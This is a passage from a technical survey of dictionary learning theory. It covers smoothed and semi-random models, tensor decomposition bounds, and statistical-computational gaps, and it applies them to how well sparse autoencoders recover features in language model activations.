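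For d = 4,096 and m = 10,000, q is 3. When Δ² is well above 64, samples from the same centre are clearly closer to each other than to other samples, so grouping them is easy. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, at Δ² = 10 low-degree polynomials need about 26 billion samples, while an algorithm with unlimited time needs about 4 million.

Carpentier and Verzelen also describe a result for 2d centres made up of d perpendicular vectors and their negatives. In dictionary terms, this is a square dictionary with one active atom per sample and a random sign. The threshold for Δ² is the smaller of 2d/N^(1/4) and √(2d). At d = 4,096 and Δ² = 10, low-degree polynomials need about 450 billion samples, while an algorithm with unlimited time needs about 3 million. *Low-degree Lower bounds for clustering in moderate dimension* (2026) notes that finding perpendicular centres amounts to decomposing a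 noisy fourth-order tensor, but that no precise sample counts seem to be known for this approach.

The hardness in these examples comes from heavy noise. At Δ² = 10, the atom contributes 10 to a sample's squared length, while the noise contributes about 4,096. Without noise, every sample would equal an atom up to sign, and we could read the dictionary off the samples. None of these clustering results covers samples with several active atoms.

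## Weakening the random model: smoothed and semi-random data

Real data are probably less random than most fast algorithms require, but not worst-case. Two kinds of model lie between these extremes. In smoothed analysis, an adversary picks the dictionary, and small random noise then perturbs it. In a semi-random model, an adversary adds to random data or alters part of it.

### Perturbing the dictionary

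Spielman and Teng introduced smoothed analysis to explain why certain algorithms perform well on realistic inputs. *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2013) applied it to tensors. An adversary chooses unit vectors in d dimensions, and Gaussian noise with variance η²/d in each coordinate moves each vector by about η. The algorithm receives the tensor built from the perturbed vectors, possibly with small errors in its entries, and must recover its terms with high probability for every choice of the original vectors.

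Perturbed atoms can still be nearly parallel. If the adversary makes two atoms identical and η = 0.1, then after perturbation and rescaling to length 1, their inner product is about 0.99.

### Flattening a tensor

Simultaneous diagonalisation needs linearly independent atoms, so it can handle at most d of them. Flattening raises this limit by grouping the indices of a higher-order tensor. In a tensor of order 5, we can treat the first two indices as one index with d² values, and the next two as another. The result is a third-order tensor of size d² × d² × d, and each term a^⊗5 becomes the product of a⊗a, a⊗a and a. The vector a⊗a lists all d² products of two entries of a, which allows far more than d such vectors to be linearly independent.

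The three atoms at 120° to each other in the plane are linearly dependent, but their vectors a⊗a are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0.25, −0.43, −0.43, 0.75) and (0.25, 0.43, 0.43, 0.75), which are independent. Simultaneous diagonalisation therefore works on the flattened tensor, even though there are more atoms than dimensions.

The method still fails on some dictionaries, such as one with the four atoms (1, 0), (0, 1), (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2). The sum of a⊗a over the first two atoms equals the sum over the last two, so the four vectors a⊗a are linearly dependent. The same happens in higher dimensions if a dictionary contains four such atoms in one plane. Even if every set of d atoms is linearly independent, flattening a fifth-order tensor works in the worst case only up to about 2d atoms.

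Noise removes such coincidences when d is large, because it tilts each of the four atoms out of the plane in a different direction. Half the sum of a⊗a over the first two atoms, minus half the sum over the last two, is zero before the perturbation and has length about 1.4η after it.

For a tensor of order p, Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers each term to within ε if

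m ≤ ½ · d^⌊(p−1)/2⌋

and the errors in the tensor's entries are at most ε(η/d)^(3^p). For d = 4,096, this allows 2,048 atoms at p = 3 or 4, and 8.4 million at p = 5 or 6. An overcomplete dictionary therefore needs a tensor of order at least 5, which has 1.2 × 10¹⁸ entries at this d. If the coefficients are symmetric around zero, their fifth cumulant vanishes and the order must be 6.

The theorem also assumes that each of the p factors in a term has its own independent noise, but a cumulant tensor repeats the same atom p times. The paper mentions partitioning the coordinates to get around this. The two halves of an atom have independent noise, so the part of a⊗a that multiplies one half by the other behaves like a product of two separately perturbed vectors. Those vectors have only d/2 entries, so at p = 5 the limit falls to d²/8 atoms, or 2.1 million for d = 4,096.

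### What a smaller perturbation costs

Linear independence is enough only if the tensor is known exactly. A tensor estimated from samples contains errors, and the decomposition amplifies them when the vectors a⊗a are nearly linearly dependent. The proof therefore bounds from below the smallest singular value of the matrix whose columns are these vectors.

The proof measures how far each column lies from the span of the others. An atom's noise is independent of the other atoms, so we can treat that span as a fixed subspace. If a constant fraction of the d² dimensions lies outside this subspace, the perturbed column almost certainly has a noticeable component outside it. This is harder to show than it would be if all d² entries had independent noise, because the column a⊗a is built from only d independent random numbers.

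For fixed p, the permitted error shrinks polynomially with η, but the exponent is very large. At p = 5, halving η reduces the permitted error by a factor of 2²⁴³, or about 10⁷³. With η = 0.1 and d = 4,096, the permitted error is about 10⁻¹¹²¹ times ε.

Much of this comes from the general proof. At p = 5, the flattening uses products of only two vectors, and a separate theorem in the paper covers this case. It shows that the smallest singular value is at least η² divided by a fixed power of d. Halving η therefore weakens the bound by a factor of 4, while the four-atom example loses only a factor of 2.

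The separate theorem's guarantee fails with probability at most e^(−√d), which is about 10⁻²⁸ for d = 4,096. A much simpler argument would give a bound that gets worse as the permitted failure probability shrinks. Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues wanted to avoid this because the dictionary is perturbed only once, so an algorithm that gets a bad instance cannot be run on a fresh one.

### Later work on smoothed tensors

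*Smoothed Analysis of Discrete Tensor Decomposition and Assemblies of Neurons* (2018) extends the analysis from Gaussian to discrete noise and improves the guarantees.

Symmetric sparse coefficients usually require a fourth-order tensor, for which the flattening theorem allows only d/2 atoms. Another approach handles up to about d² atoms if the tensor is known exactly, but as of 2013 nobody had shown that it tolerates errors. *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (2018) lists a later smoothed result for fourth-order tensors. It also studies the FOOBI algorithm, whose correctness and running time depend on whether a particular matrix is well conditioned.

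For dictionaries with m ≤ d, *Undercomplete Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors in Linear Time* (Koiran and Saha, 2024) gives an algorithm that decomposes order-3 tensors in time proportional to the size of the tensor. The paper also analyses how sensitive the decomposition is to errors when the atoms are perturbed. The algorithm tolerates only errors that shrink faster than any fixed power of 1/d.

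Bhaskara, Evert and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools for Smoothed Analysis*, found a simpler proof that products of two perturbed vectors are well conditioned. Bounding the smallest singular value of a matrix M requires showing that Mα is not close to zero for any unit vector α. The usual approach checks a fine grid of vectors α. With d²/4 columns, the grid has about e^(d²/4) points, but the noise in a single column only reduces the failure probability at each point to about e^(−d), which is too large to rule out failure across the whole grid. When α spreads its weight over many columns, the new proof uses the noise in all of them, which makes failure much less likely. When α has only a few large entries, a much smaller grid is enough.

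The same paper proves a smoothed guarantee for subspace clustering, the problem of finding several unknown subspaces from samples that each lie in one of them. Samples that use the same k atoms lie in the same k-dimensional subspace, so this result could help recover a dictionary when the samples share a small number of supports. A corrected version of the paper withdraws an earlier claim about decomposing sums of cubes of quadratic polynomials because the proof of that claim contained an error.

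### Mostly adversarial supports

Smoothing changes only the dictionary. The cumulant identity still needs independent coefficients, and in real data some atoms may regularly appear together. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan study such data in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*. Their semi-random model generates N samples as follows:

1. A fraction β of the samples get random supports. Each atom is active with probability about k/m, and knowing that a few others are active raises this probability by at most a constant factor.
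2. An adversary looks at these supports and chooses the supports of all other samples. Each may contain any k atoms.
3. Every nonzero coefficient is drawn independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, with magnitudes between 1 and a constant C.
4. The samples are put in random order.

The fraction β can be tiny, for example 1/d². Enough random samples determine A by themselves, and the adversary's samples can only add information because they are also valid combinations of the atoms. The added difficulty is therefore purely computational, and someone who knew which samples were random could avoid it by discarding the rest and running an ordinary algorithm.

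### Why the usual methods fail

Suppose all nonzero coefficients are +1 or −1, and atoms 1 and 2 always appear together in the adversary's samples. Their signs are opposite half the time, which makes x₁ + x₂ zero, so the sum of their rows in X has only about half as many nonzeros as either row. An algorithm that looks for the sparsest vectors in the row space, like that of Spielman and colleagues, would choose the sum over the true rows.

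Moment methods have a similar problem. If each atom is active in a fraction ρ of the samples, the average of x₁²x₂² is ρ² when the supports are independent, but ρ when the two atoms always appear together, which is 200 times as large at ρ = 0.005. The average is then as large as that of x₁⁴, which the methods rely on to identify atom 1.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also examine a later algorithm by Arora and colleagues. It picks two reference samples, weights every sample y by its inner products with both, and averages yyᵀ with these weights. With random supports, if the references share exactly one atom a, the average is close to a multiple of aaᵀ. But the adversary can choose supports for which a pair that doesn't share exactly one atom also gives a nearly rank-one matrix, along the sum of several atoms. The algorithm would then return a direction that isn't an atom.

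### Testing a candidate atom

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's solution is a test of whether a given unit vector z is close to an atom. It computes the absolute value of the inner product of z with every sample. If z is atom i, each inner product is the sample's coefficient xᵢ plus a small error from the other active atoms, so almost all the absolute values are either close to 0 or at least about 1. The test accepts z if enough values are large and almost none fall between these two ranges.

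A random direction fails because its inner products are too small. With ±1 coefficients, d = 4,096 and k = 20, their standard deviation is about 0.07, so they practically never reach 1.

A mixture such as (a₁ + a₂)/√2 fails for a different reason. If the two atoms are perpendicular, its inner product with a sample is about ±0.71 whenever only one of them is active, which is in the forbidden range. The random samples are important for ruling out the mixture, because the adversary may never use one of the two atoms without the other.

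The hardest case for the proof is a direction z that overlaps slightly with many atoms and occasionally has an inner product near 1 with a sample. Flipping the signs of a random third of the active coefficients in such a sample typically lowers the inner product from about 1 to about 1/3. Because the coefficients are symmetric, the new signs are as likely as the old ones. Values near 1/3 must therefore occur at least about half as often as values near 1, so z fails the test.

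When a candidate passes, the algorithm averages all samples whose inner product with z is at least 1/2. The other atoms' contributions cancel because their signs are random, so the average gives a much more accurate estimate of the atom.

To find candidates, the algorithm takes a fixed odd number of reference samples, multiplies each sample by its inner products with all of them, and averages the results. If all the references are random samples that contain the same frequently used atom, the average points close to that atom with at least constant probability. The algorithm tries every combination of references, and the test discards the bad candidates. The search takes polynomial time but is far from practical, because with three references, β = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, about one combination in 8 × 10¹² consists of random samples that all contain a given atom.

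This search finds only the atoms that appear about as often as the most common one. To find the others, the algorithm uses the atoms it has already found to select a subset of the samples in which an undiscovered atom is the most common, then repeats the search.

### The guarantee

Let the dictionary have coherence at most ν/√d and largest singular value ‖A‖. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan state that their algorithm succeeds with high probability if

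k ≤ √d / (ν^c₁ · (‖A‖m/d)^c₂ · (log m)^c₃),

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are unspecified constants. It then recovers all atoms, up to order and sign, in polynomial time. The error can be as small as any chosen inverse polynomial, and the number of samples is polynomial in d, m, k and 1/β. A smaller β increases the number of samples but does not affect the permitted k or the accuracy. The algorithm also tolerates noise in each sample, provided that it is smaller than some inverse polynomial.

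The result describes how k may grow with d but guarantees little at ordinary sizes. For a random dictionary with d = 4,096 and m = 8,192, ν is at least about 3, ‖A‖ is about 2.4 and log m is about 9. Even if all three exponents were 1, the bound on k would be about 0.5.

When all supports are random (β = 1), the same approach works for k up to about d^(2/3), ignoring similar factors. This version also requires restricted isometry. Allowing arbitrary supports lowers the exponent in the proven limit from 2/3 to 1/2.

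### When no samples are random

The required number of samples grows with 1/β, so the guarantee does not cover β = 0. Without random samples, even unlimited data may not determine the dictionary. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan give an example with four perpendicular atoms a₁ to a₄ and the alternative atoms

- b₁ = ½(a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)
- b₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)
- b₃ = ½(a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)
- b₄ = ½(a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)

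The alternative atoms bᵢ are also perpendicular unit vectors. Any combination of two original atoms aᵢ with coefficients ±1 is also a combination of two alternative atoms with coefficients ±1. For example, a₁ + a₂ = b₁ + b₂ and a₁ − a₂ = b₃ + b₄. If each sample is such a combination, with all pairs and signs equally likely, both dictionaries produce the same distribution of samples.

A sample with three active atoms distinguishes the two dictionaries, because a₁ + a₂ + a₃ needs all four atoms of the alternative, with coefficients 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove more generally that, for ±1 coefficients, polynomially many samples determine A if every three atoms appear together in at least an inverse-polynomial fraction of the samples. The result requires restricted isometry and allows k up to d divided by a power of log m. Their method runs a slightly extended version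 of the test on a fine grid of all directions, which takes exponential time.

With m = 10,000 and k = 50, there are 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples and each sample contains 19,600 of them, so covering every triple even once takes at least 8.5 million samples. The earlier uniqueness theorems require far more, since their sample counts grow like mᵏ.

For other coefficient distributions, the supports must meet a different condition. For each atom and every small set of other atoms, enough samples must contain that atom and none from the set. The random portion of a semi-random dataset ensures this, but data without a random portion can also satisfy it.

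### Which assumptions can be dropped

The table compares the conditions under which each result recovers the dictionary, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| | Smoothed dictionary | Semi-random supports | All triples appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Arbitrary before the perturbation | Nearly perpendicular atoms | Restricted isometry |
| Number of atoms, m | Up to a constant times d^⌊(p−1)/2⌋ | Enters the limit on k through m/d | No separate limit |
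| Supports | Independent across atoms | Arbitrary, except for a fraction β | Arbitrary, but every triple must appear often enough |
| Nonzero coefficients | Independent, with a nonzero cumulant of order p | Independent and symmetric, with magnitudes from 1 to C | Independent, ±1 |
| Largest k | No explicit limit | About √d | About d |
| Running time | Polynomial for fixed p | Polynomial | Exponential |

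The smoothed result does not assume random atoms, but it still assumes independent supports. The semi-random result allows supports with little randomness, provided the atoms are nearly perpendicular. Combining the two does not give a guarantee for perturbed dictionaries with adversarial supports, because similar atoms remain similar after a small perturbation. All three results also assume independent coefficient values, so none applies when two features tend to be strong at the same time, even if their supports satisfy the other assumptions.

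### Lower bounds in these models

Lower bounds for random data carry over to both models. In the smoothed model, if the adversary starts from Gaussian atoms, the perturbed atoms are Gaussian too. In the semi-random model, the adversary can choose random supports. An algorithm that works against every adversary must also work in these cases. Wein's limit of about d^(p/2) atoms therefore suggests a similar limit for smoothed tensors, but it doesn't formally prove one because his atoms have ±1 entries, which a perturbation changes.

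NP-hardness does not carry over in the same way. *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* notes that decomposing a tensor into m ≥ 6d terms is NP-hard in the worst case. But a perturbation replaces each hard tensor with a random neighbour that may be easy.

A stronger lower bound would have to exploit the adversary, for example by having it choose supports that make the random samples hard to find. The semi-random model leaves room for such a bound, because polynomially many samples determine A for k up to almost d, while Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's efficient algorithm works only up to about √d. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can handle k close to d, so the difference between √d and d may be a statistical-computational gap or only a limit of their method.

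## Applying the results to features in superposition

Researchers who look for features in a language model face a dictionary learning problem. Each token gives one sample, the vector of d activations at a chosen layer. The atoms are the feature directions, m is the number of features, k is the number active on a typical token, and N is the number of tokens.

The example in this section has d = 4,096, m = 65,536, k ≈ 65 and N = 10⁹, so there are 16 features per dimension. If all features are equally common, each is active on about one token in 1,000 (ρ ≈ 0.001), so the data contain about a million examples of each.

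The value of m is an assumption. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) treats the true number of features as undefined for real networks. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) assumes that it always exceeds the number of atoms researchers try to learn. The value of k is also uncertain, because researchers usually choose how many atoms may be active instead of measuring it.

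### Sparse autoencoders

The usual method is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder turns an activation y into estimated coefficients, and its decoder uses them to reconstruct y:

x̂ = σ(Wy + b), ŷ = Âx̂ + b′.

The columns of Â are the learned dictionary, and the entries of x̂ are called latents. Gradient descent adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce the squared error ‖y − ŷ‖². The main types of SAE differ in how they keep x̂ sparse:

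- The standard version penalises the sum of the latents, and its σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero.
- TopK keeps the k largest latents on each token.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest latents across a batch, so some tokens can have more than others.
- JumpReLU sets latents below a learned threshold to zero.
- Matryoshka SAEs must also reconstruct y from only the first few latents, which pushes common features to the front.

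Training an SAE takes polynomial time, so if SAEs reliably recover the features in some kind of data, the recovery problem is computationally easy for that data. If they fail, another polynomial-time algorithm may still succeed.

### How many tokens a typical feature needs

The low-degree bound for a planted sparse vector assumes that the data are Gaussian in every direction but one. We can get a rough estimate for a whole dictionary by treating all features except one as Gaussian background. This is a heuristic worked out here, not a published result.

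1. Suppose every coefficient has variance 1 and the atoms are spread evenly. The total variance is m, or m/d = 16 in each direction. A feature contributes 1 along its own direction, so its share of the variance there is d/m = 1/16.
2. The feature's excess fourth moment is of order 1/ρ, or about 1,000. Rescaling the total variance to 1 multiplies this by the square of the share, which leaves λ = (d/m)²/ρ, or about 4.
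3. The degree-four threshold is N ≈ d²/λ². Since ρ = k/m, this equals

N ≈ (km/d)².

In the example, that is about 1.1 million tokens, and a billion tokens is about 900 times that. With constants included, the degree-four term reaches 1 at about 980,000 tokens if the nonzero coefficients are Gaussian and at about 8.9 million if they all have the same size. Feature coefficients are usually nonnegative, so third moments can help too. The same reasoning gives a third-moment threshold of km²/d^1.5, also about 1.1 million tokens here.

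Higher-degree polynomials reduce the required number of tokens once k falls below √d = 64. If all active coefficients have size 1, sharing a feature raises the inner product of two tokens by 1, while chance overlaps between their other features change it by about k/√d. At k = 65 the two effects are almost equal. At smaller k, tokens that share a feature become easier to distinguish from those that don't.

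The earlier count of equations and unknowns suggests that about 67,000 tokens determine the dictionary. By this heuristic, there could be a gap between roughly 67,000 and 1.1 million tokens, but the example has far more tokens than that.

The estimate has two main weaknesses. First, it treats the other features as Gaussian noise, but they have structure that may help an algorithm or hinder it, as it hinders the simple spectral method when all features are equally common. Second, it treats tokens as independent samples, but tokens from the same document are not independent, so a billion tokens contain less information than a billion independent samples would.

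### Rare features

Real features differ greatly in frequency. If a feature is active on a fraction ρⱼ of tokens and is as strong as the others when active, the same calculation gives

N ≈ (k²/(ρⱼd))².

Recovering a feature that is ten times rarer requires 100 times as many tokens. With a billion tokens, the degree-four method stops working for features active on fewer than about one token in 30,000.

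A feature active on one token in 100,000 appears 10,000 times in the billion tokens of data, but the formula requires 11 billion tokens. The data still contain enough information to find it. Along the feature's direction, those 10,000 tokens lie about √(d/k), or eight, standard deviations from the centre. If the background were Gaussian, practically none of a billion tokens would lie that far out. An exhaustive search over directions could therefore find the feature, and averaging the 10,000 tokens on which it is active would give its direction to within about 5°. So in this example, a statistical-computational gap is most plausible for rare features.

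An algorithm may be able to avoid the gap by learning the common features first and subtracting them. If this removes 90% of the active features from each token, k falls from 65 to 6.5, and the required number of tokens falls by a factor of 10,000. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm for mostly arbitrary supports also uses the atoms it has found to find rarer ones. Subtraction only works if the estimates of the common features are accurate, because errors in them add to the background.

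### Number of features and active features

If the feature directions are close to random, tensor methods can handle 65,536 features, and even third-order tensors should handle about four times as many. For generic atoms, which may be correlated, the third-order guarantees cover far fewer than 65,536 features, so an algorithm would need fourth-order moments.

The difficulty of encoding is less certain. Every dictionary of this size has a coherence of at least 0.015, so the coherence condition can guarantee fast encoding for at most 33 active features. A random dictionary has a coherence of about 0.1, which reduces the guarantee to five. However, random dictionaries satisfy restricted isometry for k up to the order of d/log m, or about 370 if we ignore constants. Encoding 65 active features may therefore be easy even though the coherence condition does not guarantee it.

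| Barrier | Limit at d = 4,096 | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP-hardness of fitting | Arbitrary data | Data generated by features | Does not apply |
| Tokens that determine the dictionary (equation count) | 67,000 | 10⁹ | Enough |
| Degree-four threshold for a typical feature (heuristic) | 1.1 million tokens | 10⁹ | Enough |
| Degree-four threshold for a feature on one token in 100,000 (heuristic) | 11 billion tokens | 10⁹ | Too few |
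| Random atoms, third-order tensor | 262,000 | 65,536 | Within the limit |
| Generic atoms, third-order tensor | 8,192 | 65,536 | Needs fourth order |
| Encoding guarantee from coherence | k of 33 at best | 65 | No guarantee |
| Learning with mostly arbitrary supports | k below 64, reduced by further factors | 65 | No guarantee |

### Correlated and hierarchical features

The calculations above assume that features are active independently, but in language "golden retriever" implies "dog", and many other concepts tend to appear together. The fast algorithm for mostly arbitrary supports allows such patterns, but its guarantee does not cover k = 65 at this d.

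Some dependencies between features make recovery impossible for any algorithm. Suppose "dog" is active alone on 3% of tokens and together with "golden retriever" on another 1%, where the strength of "golden retriever" is always the same multiple of the strength of "dog". The true dictionary needs five nonzero coefficients per 100 tokens. A dictionary with one atom for "dog" and another for the combined direction reproduces the same data exactly with only four, so an algorithm that always found the sparsest dictionary would return the wrong one.

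If the two strengths vary independently, tokens with both features spread out between the two directions, which can make "golden retriever" identifiable as a separate feature. The combined atom alone then no longer reproduces these tokens exactly. An SAE may still learn it, because SAE training trades some reconstruction error for fewer active latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso link such hierarchies to feature absorption, in which the latent for a general concept stays inactive on tokens where a more specific latent already covers that concept. Absorption comes from a mismatch between the training objective and the features, so a faster or better optimiser would not necessarily fix it.

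### The amortisation gap

Sparse coding solves an optimisation problem for every token. An SAE replaces this with one matrix multiplication and one simple nonlinearity. The amortisation gap is the difference between the SAE's coefficients and the best possible ones. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-pass encoder always has this gap if m > d and two or more features can be active together.

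Their proof compares ranks. Let G = WA, so that the encoder outputs ReLU(Gx).

- If only feature i is active, with value 1, the output must be 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. So Gᵢᵢ = 1, and the other entries in that column are at most 0.
- If features i and j are both active with value 1, position i receives Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ. The output there must still be 1, so Gᵢⱼ = 0.
- Applying this to every pair makes G the m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But G is a product of matrices that pass through d dimensions, so its rank is at most d.

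For the three atoms at 120°, an encoder that takes inner products and then applies ReLU returned the exact coefficients when x = (0, 4, 0). When x = (0, 4, 4), the inner products are −4, 2 and 2, so the encoder returns (0, 2, 2). A linear program that allows only nonnegative coefficients would recover (0, 4, 4).

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse x. O'Neill and colleagues note that it does not contradict earlier proofs that one-pass encoders usually succeed on random data. A rough calculation for the example also suggests that they usually succeed. If the atoms are random and all active coefficients equal 1, interference changes the inner product with an atom by about √(k/d), or 0.13. An encoder with a threshold of 0.6 would identify the active features without error on about nine tokens in ten, although their estimated strengths would be off by about 13%. Weak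 features would be harder to separate from interference.

Handling every combination of features is a much stricter requirement. Shi and colleagues report that, to meet it, a single linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features, while sparse optimisation needs a nearly linear width. In the example, k² is about 4,300, slightly more than d, and k log m is about 730.

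The 2026 paper *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* states explicitly that the gap is zero only if the encoder is trained well enough as well as flexible enough.

The amortisation gap limits how accurately an SAE's encoder can compute coefficients, not how well atoms can be found. After training, one can keep the SAE's dictionary and compute the coefficients with an optimisation algorithm instead of the encoder. The two tasks still affect each other during training, because the decoder learns from the coefficients the encoder produces.

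O'Neill and colleagues compared sparse coding, an SAE and an encoder with an extra hidden layer on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions, three active in each sample. Sparse coding estimated the coefficients over 10% better than the SAE and learned a dictionary about 10% closer to the true one. The deeper encoder improved the dictionary by a similar amount. In a larger test with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions and 20 active, they trained encoders directly on the true coefficients, and the deeper encoder's advantage grew slightly.

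### When the best SAE misses the features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask whether an SAE would find the true features if training reached the lowest possible error. They study SAEs without biases or a sparsity penalty, whose encoder is the transpose of the decoder. For certain symmetric arrangements of features, they derive an optimal SAE whose atoms match the true features. Its latents may still be wrong because the features interfere with one another.

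One example uses three atoms at 120° to each other, with x = (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0), so it misses two of the three active features. Part of this loss is unavoidable because (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation as x, but a better encoder would at least have returned (0.4, 0.2, 0).

In another example, two features point in opposite directions with strengths 1.0 and 0.8. The SAE outputs 0.2 for the first and 0 for the second. Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking. The SAE's output is the sparsest nonnegative encoding, so the original strengths were lost before the SAE received the activation.

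They also prove that the SAE recovers all features when the features are extremely sparse, because almost every nonzero activation then contains only one feature. In the example, fewer than one token in 10²⁶ would have at most one active feature, so the features are not sparse enough for this result. The theorem also requires that no two atoms have a positive inner product. At most 2d nonzero vectors in d dimensions can satisfy this condition. That limit is 8,192 in the example, so the condition cannot hold for all 65,536 features.

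Without a sparsity penalty, a ReLU SAE with at least 2d latents can reconstruct every activation perfectly, whatever the features are, by using the coordinate axes and their negatives as its atoms. At these widths the true dictionary therefore cannot be the only optimum, which seems to contradict the uniqueness theorem. For the three atoms at 120°, an SAE with four latents achieves a lower error with the axes than with the true atoms. Low reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features, unless the SAE also has to be sparse.

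### Experiments with known features

Standard evaluations on real activations cannot show whether an SAE has found the network's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, and restricted some of them so that every atom kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The restricted SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model's answers, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. In a space with this many dimensions, a random direction is almost never that similar to a particular feature, so an SAE can score well without recovering the true atoms.

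Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated data from known features. They used 3,200 random atoms in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave the SAEs the correct width and sparsity. They counted an atom as recovered if some learned atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none, although each of these three SAEs explained about 67% of the variance. With so many atoms per dimension, an SAE can reconstruct much of the data from the wrong directions.

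In a second test, feature frequencies ranged from about one sample in 16 to one in 316,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three types recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. If each type recovered exactly the most common features, the frequency cutoff was about one sample in 1,100 for TopK and about one in 35 for the others. Rare features contribute little to the average reconstruction error, so training can reduce that error without learning them.

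Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active per sample. Of these, 10,880 belong to hierarchies, and the features also have weaker correlations with one another. The SAEs had 4,096 latents, so they could match at most a quarter of the features, and were trained on 200 million samples. None of the five SAE types performed perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true atoms best, despite poor reconstruction.

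The more likely obstacles behind these results are the dependencies between features, the small number of latents and the training methods. The limits for independent features do not explain the results. Even a feature active on one sample in 2,000, the lowest base rate in the benchmark, needs only about nine million samples by the heuristic formula, and the number of features is below d^1.5, which is about 21,300.

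A stronger encoder did not solve the problem either. Matching pursuit SAEs encode each sample with a greedy search much like orthogonal matching pursuit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these SAEs reconstruct the data well by fitting interference between features, without learning the true atoms. O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, found that better encoding went together with a better dictionary. A flexible encoder can make good use of correct atoms, but it can also compensate for wrong ones.

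*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) shows that the number of active latents can greatly affect how many features an SAE recovers. Bal trained a small network to store 32 features in eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well. TopK SAEs with 128 latents were then trained on the network's activations. With 13 active latents, the SAE recovered 11% of the 22 features, while with four it recovered all of them. The reconstruction error was about 34 times as large with four active latents as with 13, so choosing the SAE with the lowest error would have selected the worst dictionary.

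Even a correct direction may not be useful for monitoring. Bal found that the matching latent never became active for two of the 22 recovered features in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 in a poorly trained one. One cause is that recovery scores usually ignore signs. An atom that points exactly opposite to a feature counts as a perfect match, but a latent that responds only to positive inner products will not detect the feature. For this reason, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) separately scores whether the atoms match and whether the latents are active on the right samples.

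### Failure of a method and hardness of the problem

Korznikov and colleagues say the mismatch between reconstruction and recovery is to be expected, because classical dictionary learning can be NP-hard or have several solutions. But their results on data with equally common features point to a different explanation. TopK found almost all the atoms, so the samples contained enough information and a fast algorithm could use it. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka therefore failed on a solvable problem. Tillmann's NP-hardness theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it does not apply to this experiment.

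The ranking of methods also depends on the setup. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, TopK had an average best match of 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. Matryoshka scored 0.31 and 0.38, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found Matryoshka best among the types they tested, using different settings and a different matching score. In O'Neill and colleagues' small test, a standard dictionary learning algorithm from a software library outperformed their simple implementations of SAEs and sparse coding. A poor result from one implementation is weak evidence about how hard the problem itself is.

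Researchers have also reported that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features. This has several explanations that do not involve a statistical-computational gap:

- Training may stop at different local optima, even if another fast algorithm would find the best one.
- The SAE may be too small. Suppose two SAEs with 16,384 latents each learn a random quarter of 65,536 equally common features. Only a quarter of their atoms will agree, even though every atom is correct.
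- Several dictionaries may fit the data equally well, as in the example of "dog" and "golden retriever". The data then do not determine the answer, whereas a gap requires that they do.

Agreement between runs would not prove recovery either, because all runs may share the same bias, such as a preference for combined atoms.

Evidence for a gap would have to come from planted data, where the true dictionary is known. It would need a proof or an exhaustive search showing that N samples determine the dictionary, and tests in which all known fast methods fail with the same N. These methods should include tensor decomposition, algorithms that group samples by shared atoms, and several well-tuned SAEs. The samples should contain some noise in every entry, and the failures should persist as d grows, because it is hard to infer from small instances how the difficulty scales.

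The setup with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions would be a good starting point. Counting equations suggests that about 4,000 samples determine the dictionary, while the heuristic threshold is about 410,000. If every fast method failed at, say, 50,000 samples, one would still need to show that 50,000 samples determine the atoms. Exhaustive search is impossible at this size, but one could start training from the true dictionary. If that run stays near the true atoms and fits the data clearly better than any run from a random start, the objective has a good solution that the other runs did not reach. This is weaker evidence than exhaustive search, since a completely different dictionary might fit just as well.
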